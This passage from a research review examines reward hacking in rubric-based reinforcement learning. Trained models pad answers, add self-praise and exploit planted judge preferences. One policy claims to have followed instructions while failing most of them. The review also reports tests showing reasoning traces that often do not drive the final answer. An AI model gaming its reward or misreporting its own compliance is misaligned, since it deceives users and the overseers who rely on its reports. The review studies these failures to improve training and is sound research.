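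Ryu and colleagues also tested whether the low weight on absence-based criteria causes the problem. They had a language model raise those weights, then retrained the policy. The new answers were almost as long (9,106 characters), and the win rate against the untrained model rose only to 8.5 per cent. Low weight is therefore probably not the whole explanation. A criterion against inventing eligibility rules, for instance, does not discourage padding at any weight.

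Another of their results is a reason for caution about the size of the reversal. Two of their other policies, trained with modified rewards, wrote answers of about 6,700 characters. These policies beat the untrained model 21 and 14 per cent of the time under Mahmoud and colleagues' judging instructions, but 89 and 65 per cent of the time under instructions from a different study. Ryu and colleagues did not report how the policy with the ordinary rubric reward fared under the second set of instructions. It might also have done much better, so the 78.4 per cent may partly reflect how Mahmoud and colleagues defined a good answer.

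The results also vary by subject. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which attributes the reversal to the way the criteria are added up, two judges without rubrics compared trained and untrained models in four areas. Both preferred the untrained model in medicine, one in 66 per cent of pairs and the other in 94 per cent, and both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing. They disagreed in science, where one preferred the untrained model in 90 per cent of pairs and the other in 1 per cent. The figures are averages over three training runs, so the reversal in medicine is unlikely to be due to one unusual run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tests dropping criteria at random as a remedy, also found that the training judge's score kept rising after a stronger judge's score had peaked.

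Some rubric training does not produce padding. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to generate better rubrics, tested by training three small models on 2,000 everyday user queries. The models improved by completing the tasks properly, and their answers did not become longer or more heavily formatted.

The choice of reward can also determine which habits a model picks up. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) compared policies trained with several rubric-based rewards on 541 instruction-following prompts. The policy trained with one of the rewards ended 133 answers with a summary or an assessment of its own work, compared with 10 for the untrained model and between 15 and 23 for the policies trained with the other rewards. Many of the 133 endings included a claim that the answer had followed the instructions, although the policy failed 63 per cent of the constraints on capital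 letters.

### What happens when researchers plant a preference in the judge?

Mahmoud and colleagues' analysis is correlational. Disclaimers, length and errors all increased during training, but the analysis cannot show that the mix of criteria caused the decline in quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took a more direct approach. They built a training environment called CHERRL, in which they add a known preference to the judge and watch whether the policy learns to satisfy it. The reward is

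$$r = q + \alpha b$$

where *q* is the ordinary rubric score, from 0 to 1, and *b* is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it does not. The bonus α was 0.5 in the main experiments. Because the researchers record *q* and *b* separately, they can see whether the policy is improving its answers or collecting the bonus.

Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, rewarding one of four features in each run. Reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, where total reward kept rising while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell.

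| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Training step when hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm closing words | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | A stock closing phrase ("feel free") | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | A three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The *odds ratio* is the odds that a good answer contained the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer did, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers. Policies generally learned such features sooner, probably because training was already encouraging the answers that contained them. Self-praise was more common in bad answers and took hundreds of steps longer to spread.

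A policy also had to be able to produce a feature in order to exploit it. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained model for each feature, it succeeded at least 95 per cent of the time with words, tone and self-praise, but only 66 per cent with the three-part format. Once the policy had begun to exploit the format, it also spread more slowly than the other features.

The planted preferences reduced the benefit of training. Without a bonus, training on HealthBench raised the model's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4. The score reached only 44.4 with a bonus for the stock phrase and 43.2 with a bonus for warm closing words. With a bonus for self-praise, the model scored 36.1, which was lower than before training.

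A bonus of 0.5 is large, at half the range of the rubric score, and a real judge's preference may be weaker and less consistent. But a smaller bonus of 0.3 for the stock phrase only delayed the hacking from step 91 to step 133.

Wang and colleagues did not plant a preference for disclaimers, but their results suggest that a policy would quickly learn to add them in medicine, where sound answers often include a referral and any model can write one. Learning this might take much longer in other fields. The bonus for warm closing words, which the policy learned first on health questions, had no visible effect on the instruction-following tasks by the end of training, probably because the policy rarely wrote such words there and so had little chance to discover the reward.

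## Why can a longer list outscore a better decision?

A longer list can outscore a better decision because developers usually grade an answer with a weighted sum of criteria, called *additive aggregation*, which lets several easy items make up for one missed decision. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that additive aggregation is a major reason why rubric training can make medical answers worse. When the researchers kept every criterion but stopped summing them one by one, they recovered about a third of the quality lost in training. Mahmoud and colleagues were the first to report that judges prefer trained models when grading with the rubric and untrained ones when grading without it, but they attributed the reversal to rubrics that leave out important failings rather than to additive aggregation.

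### How easy items buy back a missed decision

Suppose that a rubric for the workshop owner's question has ten criteria of equal weight. Five concern the choice between the contracts:

- the answer recommends contract A;
- it says what each contract pays if the timber supplier fails;
- it gives the chance of failure at which the contracts are equally good;
- it tells the owner to check on the broken saw;
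- it tells the owner to set aside cash for wages.

An answer meets the other five criteria by commenting on rent, demand, legal risk, insurance and finding more customers. A short answer that meets only the first five criteria scores 0.5. A long answer that covers everything except which contract to sign scores 0.9. A developer could give the recommendation extra weight, but the short answer would score higher only if the recommendation counted more than five times as much as each other criterion.

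Training strengthens this effect because it rewards whatever raises the score most easily. If $p_i$ is the probability that the policy's answer meets criterion *i*, the expected reward is

$$E[r] = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In the workshop rubric, making any criterion 10 percentage points more likely to be met adds 0.01 to the expected reward, however difficult it is. The researchers compare deciding how urgently a patient needs care with reminding the patient to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, while almost any model can write the reminder. If both carry the same weight, the reward provides no incentive to improve the decision rather than add the reminder. This argument shows what the reward encourages, but it doesn't prove that a training algorithm will respond to that incentive.

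### Grouping and failure clauses

The researchers' alternative is *conjunctive grouping*, in which a group of criteria earns credit only if the answer meets all of them. The reward becomes

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it does not, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group *k*. If the five criteria about the choice form one group and the five general remarks form another, the short answer completes one group and the long answer completes the other. Both score 0.5. Grouping has removed the long answer's advantage, but it has not put the short answer ahead.

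When the reward depends on meeting all five criteria in a group, the policy gains most by improving on the one it meets least often. Suppose it recommends the right contract 30 per cent of the time and meets each of the other four criteria 90 per cent of the time, independently. If the group is worth 0.5, making the right recommendation 10 percentage points more likely adds 0.033 to the expected reward (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9⁴), while the same improvement in one of the other criteria adds 0.011.

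A *failure clause* is a condition under which a group scores 0, whatever else the answer contains. If the group of general remarks had the clause "fails if the remarks take the place of a clear recommendation", the long answer would score 0 and the short answer would still score 0.5. An ordinary penalty is weaker, because a policy could offset a deduction of 0.1 by adding one more item.

The researchers' full method, ProRubric, uses both ideas. Before training, a language model sorts each checklist into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task, then rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a failure clause. The judge returns one yes/no verdict per group. In one example, about a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, 32 criteria become four groups: urgent evaluation (weight 59), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication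 (20).

This example also shows two weaknesses. The groups keep the summed weights of their criteria, so the possible causes count for twice as much as the advice to get urgent help. An answer that omitted that advice would fail the first group and probably the last, but it could still earn 154 of the 233 points. The urgent-evaluation group also earns nothing if the answer leaves out whether the user should eat or drink, even if it includes advice to go to hospital at once.

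Other researchers have made penalties harder to offset in similar ways. *CARE* (2026), a method for updating rubrics during training, sets the whole reward to zero if an answer breaks any constraint against reward hacking. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) cancels an image's positive preference reward when a check detects a known exploit. It gives no reward for avoiding the exploit, so that the check doesn't become another target for the model to optimize.

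### Testing the reward before any training

Researchers tested a prediction of the incentive argument without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
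| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could drop its most important recommendation, name one extra item and score roughly 6 points higher. The paraphrases did not change the meaning, so a score change of about one point is probably noise. A vague reference to the topic earned nothing, which suggests that the judge gave credit for recognisable terms.

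Grouping removed the gain from naming an item, and ProRubric also lowered the score for adding the needless test. But even under ProRubric, deleting the key advice lowered the score by only 2.2 points, no more than naming an item had added. Perhaps many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the group that contained the advice, so they had little credit to lose. ProRubric mostly stopped rewarding empty additions but did much less to penalize a worse decision.

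### Coverage rises and appropriateness falls

To see what policies learn from the weighted sum, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts three times with different random seeds. They measured *coverage*, the score on HealthBench's usual rubrics, and *appropriateness*, the score on a separate set of HealthBench criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. Appropriateness measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

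Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Average answer length grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. Most published work reports only coverage, and by that measure the training would have looked like a success. Appropriateness also fell by more than half for the larger Qwen3-8B, from 62.5 to 29.5.

In a separate set of runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps, so stopping training somewhat early would not have prevented most of the damage.

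One test prompt reads "My baby has a fever." Under one physician criterion, the answer should recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in text. Under the other, it should either request the missing information that determines whether the baby needs emergency care or explain what to do in each likely situation. The policy trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,890 characters and met neither criterion, while the ProRubric policy wrote 5,277 and met both. The longer answer lacked the cautions that would have told the parent what to do, so its problem was not simply that it contained too many.

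The size of the fall in appropriateness depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the main figures, but only 8.2 with a judge from the same family as the one used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect), though it did worse on criteria about complex responses. The two judges also disagreed more often after training. The judge from the training family accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on 28 per cent of the physician criteria for the untrained model and about 45 per cent for the trained one. Part of the fall may therefore come from the model learning what one family of judges accepts, in addition to any effect of the sum.

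### Length as the vehicle

Answers were about four times as long after training as before, so length is an obvious explanation for the higher scores. Some developers now correct HealthBench scores for length. The researchers tested length and other explanations by changing one part of the training at a time.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
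| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, adjusted weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |

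Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but recovered only 1.1 of the 28.1 points lost. Grouping the same criteria recovered 8.9 points (32 per cent of the loss), and using a single overall mark recovered 10.7 (38 per cent), although answers in both cases were still more than 10,000 characters long. The researchers therefore attribute the loss to summing the criteria rather than to length. They argue that the sum rewards the policy for adding items, which make the answers longer. A tighter limit makes the policy add less, but it doesn't make the decision worth more points.

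The evidence supports this for the kind of shortening tested. It doesn't show that length is harmless, because the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. One of the physician criteria for the fever case also penalises verbosity directly. Another test limited both policies to 2,048 tokens so that length wouldn't decide the comparison. In blind comparisons with a clear winner, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers over the weighted-sum policy's 83 per cent of the time in medicine and 79 per cent in science.

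Adjusting the weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of criteria marked as critical, removed the weight from duplicates and formatting, and turned criteria that required needless tests into penalties. Tripling may have been too little. In the workshop example, tripling the recommendation's weight would still leave the long answer ahead, 0.75 to 0.58.

The training data was probably not the cause. The researchers also trained a model by ordinary imitation on the answers with the highest rubric score out of six attempts. Its appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. Selecting answers by rubric score can therefore work well when the policy does not then optimise the score itself. However, the 8-billion-parameter version of the imitation-trained model lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level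 science.

### Credit that depends on another criterion

Some criteria should count only if another one holds. For example, advice to set aside cash for contract A's late payment is of little use in an answer that recommends contract B. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) say *false credit propagation* occurs when a reward or penalty counts even though the condition that justifies it is missing. This can happen even when the judge gets every criterion right. In one of their examples, a penalty for leaving out a statement of medical uncertainty should mainly apply when the answer gives clinical advice.

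Their remedy, GEAR, uses a language model to map which criteria depend on which. If criterion *i* depends on criterion *j*, the judge's score $p_i$ becomes

$$\hat q_i = p_i\,\big(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\,\lambda\big)$$

Here $\hat q_j$ is the adjusted score of the condition, and λ is the share of credit that remains when the condition fails. λ is 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply without the condition. Suppose the judge gives the advice about cash 0.9, and the advice depends strongly on the recommendation. The advice then counts for 0.9 if the answer recommends contract A and 0.18 if it does not.

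With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the plain sum averaged 66.4 across three benchmarks in health, writing and law, and GEAR averaged 72.6. Strict gating, which removes all of a criterion's credit when its condition fails, averaged 64.0. On human-labelled cases, strict gating kept 23 per cent of the credit that answers deserved, and GEAR kept 65 per cent. A judge that wrongly rejects one condition can remove all credit for the criteria that depend on it, which is a risk for conjunctive grouping too.

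These benchmarks grade answers against rubrics, so their scores measure coverage more than appropriateness. Lv and colleagues also ran a blind comparison in which people preferred GEAR's answers to those from the plain sum in 73 per cent of the pairs that were not ties. But the comparison measured how well answers seemed to fit the rubric, so it doesn't show whether a patient would get better advice.

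Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, independently noticed that meeting additional criteria can offset failing essential ones. In their system for questions about images, an answer gets zero reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The long answer about the workshop would score 0 under this rule if the recommendation were essential. The system did better than training on final answers alone, but it changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the rule.

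*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) also makes an informal case for judging criteria one at a time. It argues that when a judge compares two whole answers, differences on the other criteria can hide an improvement on one, and that the signal about each criterion weakens as more are added. One result in the ProRubric study fits this concern. When all the criteria were merged into a single yes/no group, every answer to a prompt got the same reward about two thirds of the time, so the algorithm had nothing to compare. Coverage was 33.5, lower than with several groups. But one overall mark from 1 to 10 gave higher coverage and appropriateness than the weighted sum, so any loss of detail was evidently not decisive there. Gunjal and colleagues had also found that a single mark based on the whole rubric worked best overall.

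Strictness doesn't seem to be why grouping worked. A version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group scored 36.3 on appropriateness, almost the same as the all-or-nothing version, so the researchers don't claim that requiring every criterion is the best rule. In their more successful rewards, no criterion is scored and added up on its own.

### Are missing penalties the real cause?

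The same experiments support Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that rubrics leave out penalties for bad content. Under the weighted sum, an answer lost no points for recommending a needless test because no criterion ruled it out. The researchers also added one criterion to every rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user. Appropriateness under the weighted sum then rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as it did with grouping.

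That criterion had two advantages over an ordinary penalty. It carried between a sixth and a third of the rubric's total weight, and it tested almost the same thing as the physician criteria used to measure success. Even so, the result suggests that the sum is not the only cause.

Missing penalties also can't be the only cause, because grouping helped without adding penalties. Combining the two changes worked better than either alone. With the extra criterion, ProRubric reached 43.1 and the single overall mark reached 44.1. The study's science rubrics already included negative weights, but training on their weighted sum still reduced appropriateness.

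Ryu and colleagues found that the way a penalty enters the reward matters a great deal. They added two criteria to a weighted sum, one against unnecessary content and one against false claims. The trained model's win rate against the untrained model was 4.3 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent without them. They then measured precision, the share of an answer's sentences that were both necessary and correct, and combined it with coverage as a harmonic mean:

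$$F = \frac{2PC}{P + C}$$

*P* is precision and *C* is coverage. An answer with coverage of 0.9 and precision of 0.1 has an ordinary average of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18, so high coverage can't make up for padding. The experiment changed the penalty and the aggregation together, and the win rate rose to 68.0 per cent. This fits the view that a rubric needs to penalize bad content and also keep good content from cancelling it out.

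### Results that the explanation does not cover

The researchers repeated the comparison in four areas, using four general criteria for appropriateness. The criteria were whether an answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, left out unhelpful material and separated supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Area | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
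|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved even though the reward also favoured additions there. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised the weighted sum by 18.9 points in writing, close to the 22.7 points in medicine. The incentive to add material therefore doesn't by itself predict whether answers will get worse. The researchers suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of attaching it at the end, but they leave the question open.

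This explanation only partly fits science. Science criteria require things such as a derivation, so 195 of 300 edits that merely named an item left the reward unchanged. Grouping the original criteria, giving one overall mark or rewriting each criterion separately recovered at most 3.2 points. ProRubric, which both grouped and rewrote the criteria, recovered 7.5. So in science, both the wording of the criteria and the way a judge combines them matter.

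The science results also help explain why judges without a rubric disagreed sharply about which model was better. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, but when asked separately, it rated almost all of those answers as padded or repetitive. The extra completeness apparently outweighed the length in its choices. That can be reasonable when broad coverage is the aim, as on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, where the weighted-sum policy scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1.

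Even in medicine, ProRubric left appropriateness 17 points below the untrained model's. The researchers attribute this to scores still being added across groups, which lets a policy make up for failing one group by completing another. Their own results cast doubt on that explanation, because appropriateness was practically the same (36.9) with a single group, where there are no other groups to add.

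A more likely explanation is that every version of the reward still gave higher scores to answers with more content. In a small comparison of 35 medical answers, adding relevant but unrequested material raised the weighted sum by 41 points and the ProRubric reward by 49. ProRubric came closer to the untrained model when the researchers added a moderate KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. It then reached 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, with answers averaging 4,900 characters. With the same penalty, the weighted sum reached only 27.9 on appropriateness.

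## Do the considerations a model lists affect its conclusion?

The considerations a language model lists affect its conclusion on some questions and not on others. On easy questions, models often settle on an answer early and keep discussing the options without changing it, while on hard questions the answer depends much more on the written reasoning. Most of this evidence comes from *reasoning traces*, the text a model writes before its final answer. Researchers have also tested the explanations in final answers, but apparently not the risks and alternatives that models add to their advice.

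### Rubrics that grade deliberation

Some rubrics grade how a model deliberates instead of what it concludes. *MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 moral dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning, about 23 per dilemma. They assigned each criterion to one of five dimensions and weighted it from −3 to 3. An LLM judge checked the reasoning traces of 14 models against these criteria on half of the dilemmas. For closed models, the judge usually received a summary of the trace.

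| Dimension | What the reasoning should do | Share of all criteria | Criteria satisfied, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Name the relevant moral considerations | 38.6% | 52.7% |
| Logical process | Explain how the considerations interact and weigh them | 24.2% | 47.9% |
| Clear process | Proceed systematically and support each claim | 13.1% | 53.6% |
| Helpful outcome | Set out the possible actions and their implications | 16.1% | 50.1% |
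| Harmless outcome | Avoid illegal or harmful advice | 7.9% | 81.1% |

All 14 models did worse at integrating considerations than at identifying them, by 4.8 points on average. The gap was 9.5 points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1.4 for GPT-OSS-20B. Integrating considerations seems somewhat harder than identifying them, but a gap this small doesn't show that models list considerations and then ignore them. The criteria for integration may be stricter.

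The models differed more in helpfulness. Claude Opus 4.1 satisfied 32.3 per cent of the criteria for a helpful outcome, and GPT-5-mini satisfied 71.1 per cent. In the Claude models' traces, the researchers often found a detached analysis of the considerations followed by a "nuanced compromise" without concrete steps.

A longer trace has more chances to meet a criterion, so the researchers also report a corrected score:

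$$\text{corrected score} = \text{score} \times \frac{1000}{\text{average length in characters}}$$

The correction divides a model's score by the length of its traces in thousands of characters. A model that scores 60 with traces of 3,000 characters ends up with 20, while one that scores 45 with 1,500 characters ends up with 30. The correction is severe, because a model that writes twice as much must score twice as high to end up with the same score. It also changes the ranking within model families. The largest model came first in none of the five families before the correction and in four after it. The percentages in the table do not include this correction.

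The rubrics are designed not to favor a particular conclusion. For 30 dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for opposite choices, and the two sets scored almost the same (0.53 and 0.55). This is fair when both choices are defensible, but it also means that a trace can score well whether or not its considerations led to the choice.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that the benchmark underestimates models. They had models write a rubric for each dilemma, as the experts had done. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics from three frontier models captured 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the experts' rubrics, while the same models' open-ended answers scored 68.2 to 71.9. Zhu and Lazar also had language models rewrite the 44 per cent of human criteria that seemed too specific. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

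The reply makes a good case that models know which considerations are relevant, but offers less evidence on whether they use them. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, wrote rubrics that captured 81.2 per cent of the human content, yet its own answers scored 54.4, so a thorough list of considerations is evidently easy to produce. Zhu and Lazar also observe that some human criteria require an answer to name a consideration and explain how it affects the overall reasoning, whereas the matching model-written criterion usually covers a single point. If the rewriting removed such requirements, part of the increase came from dropping the harder part of the task. They accept that this kind of rubric can't test whether a recommendation fits the weighing that precedes it.

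### Declaring a method and carrying it out

A rubric can at least distinguish between an answer that announces a method and one that applies it. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe a system that uses language models to write and refine rubrics. One of its steps looks for *shallow* criteria, which a weak, evasive answer could meet while a strong one fails. A language model flags a criterion if it

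- only prohibits something, so that an answer with no content would pass;
- rewards hedging over reasonable assumptions and a usable analysis;
- tests whether the answer declares a method, not whether it carries the method out.

One of the examples is "Provides explicit formulas or step-by-step procedures", and the suggested replacement requires a specific result calculated by a specific method. For the furniture workshop, "Says that it weighed the supplier risk against the higher payment" would be a shallow criterion. "Calculates an expected payoff of 94 for contract A and compares it with 80 for contract B" would test whether the model actually weighed them.

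The rule about hedging is more debatable, because a reader may need to see which values are labelled as assumptions to know which numbers to replace. The rule discourages giving credit for those labels and instead requires the answer to state the assumed value and use it consistently. The instructions do protect safety criteria that are necessary for the task.

A separate filter removes criteria that a weaker model's answers meet noticeably more often than a stronger model's. In one case, a user in a Nigerian village asked whether lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, was available there. The filter removed a generated criterion that required the answer to make clear that it did not replace a consultation. Gemini 3 Flash met this criterion by closing with "I am an AI, not a doctor". GPT-5.2 did not meet it, although it explained which procedures need a trained clinician and when to travel. The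 physicians' own rubric scored GPT-5.2's answer much higher than Gemini 3 Flash's (0.705 compared with 0.410).

Across four benchmarks, the two filters together raised the average rank correlation with expert rubrics only from 0.395 to 0.408.

Even a criterion that requires a calculation can't show that the calculation affected the choice, because a model could choose contract A first and write a correct calculation afterwards. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) raises the same worry about moral justifications, which can be fluent without having any causal connection to the model's output. Finding out whether the reasoning affected the output requires an intervention.

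### How the causal tests work

Suppose a model discusses six risks in its reasoning trace and then recommends contract A. Researchers have three main ways to find out whether discussing the risks affected the recommendation.

- In *early decoding*, they train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations. If the probe can already identify contract A after the first risk, the discussion of the other five probably did not decide the matter.
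- In *forced answering*, they cut the trace after the first risk and make the model answer immediately. If it still chooses A, it did not need the rest.
- In *step perturbation*, they alter one step, delete everything after it and let the model continue. If they change "failure is unlikely" to "failure is almost certain" and the model switches to B, the recommendation depended on that step.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, applied early decoding and forced answering to two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Another language model, the monitor, read each reasoning trace up to a given point and reported which answer, if any, the text had indicated.

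When the probe can identify the answer but the monitor cannot, the model has an answer that its text doesn't yet reveal. Boppana and colleagues call this *performative* reasoning. To measure it, they compared the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over a trace. A difference near zero means the text and the internal answer developed together.

| Model | MMLU-Redux (easier) | GPQA-Diamond (harder) |
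|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Both models reasoned more performatively on the easier questions, and forced answering gave the same pattern. GPT-OSS-120B still had a sizeable gap on the harder set, so difficulty alone does not explain the performative reasoning.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the model's final answer with more than 90 per cent confidence. The model then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change. This resembles reviewing several alternatives in advice after the choice is settled.

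In another trace, on a question about Python 3, the probe initially predicted an answer based on Python 2 syntax. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction moved to the correct answer. Backtracking and other signs of reconsideration were about twice as common in traces where the probe's confidence was not high throughout (0.045 per step, compared with 0.020 where it was). These signs usually reflect some real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues could not consistently match individual reconsiderations with shifts in the probe's prediction.

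Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95 per cent confidence saved 68 per cent of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 97 per cent of the accuracy. Most, but not all, of the skipped text was therefore unnecessary for the answer.

### Altering a step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested three small models by step perturbation. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in several steps, inserted an error into one step and had the model continue from there. The model could ignore the error, correct it openly or follow it to a wrong answer. The table shows how often the models followed the error.

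| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's ordinary accuracy was 86.5 per cent on school mathematics, 74.8 per cent on the exam questions and 57.9 per cent on the difficult tasks, so it depended more on its written steps where it was weaker. The comparison is not quite fair, because the errors were wrong numbers or operations in mathematics and false statements elsewhere. When Jia and Mu used the same kind of numerical error in school mathematics and a harder arithmetic task, Gemma followed it in 3.9 per cent of cases in the first and 64.5 per cent in the second.

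The DeepSeek model fits the pattern less well. Its training for reasoning seems to have made it more resistant to errors, and Jia and Mu kept only its longer traces, which changed the mix of questions.

Human annotators checked a random sample of Gemma's continuations and found that the model followed the error in none of the mathematics cases, 15 per cent of the exam cases and 24 per cent of the difficult ones. The automatic labels had put the last figure at 44 per cent, partly because the scoring mishandled answers given as words or letters. The order is the same with the human labels, but the gap between exam questions and difficult tasks is much smaller.

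A model that does not change its answer when an error is inserted into its reasoning is usually behaving well. It may have read the altered step, identified the error and kept the right answer. The test shows that the answer did not depend on that step, but not that the model ignored it.

### Why do easy questions show more idle reasoning?

A model can often recall the answer to an easy question while it processes the prompt, before it writes anything, so its written reasoning has little effect on the answer. On a hard question, it needs intermediate results, which it writes down and builds on. An error in one of them can then make the answer wrong.

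Training helps explain why the model keeps writing. Boppana and colleagues point out that developers train reasoning models mainly for correct final answers. This rewards relevant, mostly accurate text but gives the model little incentive to stop early or to reveal that the answer is already settled.

Difficulty also depends on the model. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, a probe could generally identify the final answer earlier when the model was larger. Within MMLU, where all questions share a format, the share of errors that Gemma followed ranged from 7.5 per cent in high-school psychology to 53.7 per cent in global facts. Today's frontier models are much stronger than any of these, so more everyday questions are probably easy for them. Discussion that doesn't affect the conclusion could therefore become more common as models improve, unless developers train them to leave it out.

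### Arguments for and against refusing

Decisions about whether to refuse a request are closer to advice, because the trace may contain arguments on both sides. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied these decisions in four open models of moderate size. A probe on the first token of the trace could already distinguish eventual refusals from eventual compliance, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

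To test individual arguments, the researchers collected four traces for each of 500 prompts. Language models labelled every sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Wherever the text swung from one side to the other, the researchers cut the trace before and after the swing, and generated 100 final responses from each point. The effect of the swing is

$$\Delta = s\,(q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}})$$

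where *q* is the share of responses that refuse, and *s* is 1 for a swing towards refusal and −1 for a swing towards compliance. If 40 of the 100 responses refuse before a swing towards refusal and 70 refuse after it, the effect is 0.30.

Depending on the model, 15 to 34 per cent of the traces contained at least one swing. Between 71 and 92 per cent of the swings had no statistically significant effect. About three quarters occurred when at least 95 per cent of the responses already went the same way. A trace could therefore argue for compliance and then for refusal even when the outcome was almost certain throughout.

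The swings that had a significant effect moved the outcome in the direction of the argument 87 to 98 per cent of the time, so real deliberation does occur. The test may also miss some deliberation, because a hundred responses can fail to reveal a small shift and an argument for refusing can't raise a refusal rate already near 100 per cent. Many of the requests may also have had an obvious answer. Still, allowing the models to think did not solve the harder problem of telling harmful requests from harmless ones, since no model both complied less with harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones.

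*Principled Under Pressure* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence that the considerations a model raises can affect its choice. Models did either moral reasoning or a non-moral task before choosing an action. In scenarios that put the model under pressure, moral reasoning reduced the choices that violated a moral norm to about 30 per cent of their level after the non-moral task for Llama 3.1, and to 72 per cent for OLMo 3. OLMo 3 usually had to choose before it had finished reasoning. Naming the norm accounted for about a third of the effect in OLMo 3, so merely mentioning a consideration can apparently influence a later choice.

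### Explanations in final answers

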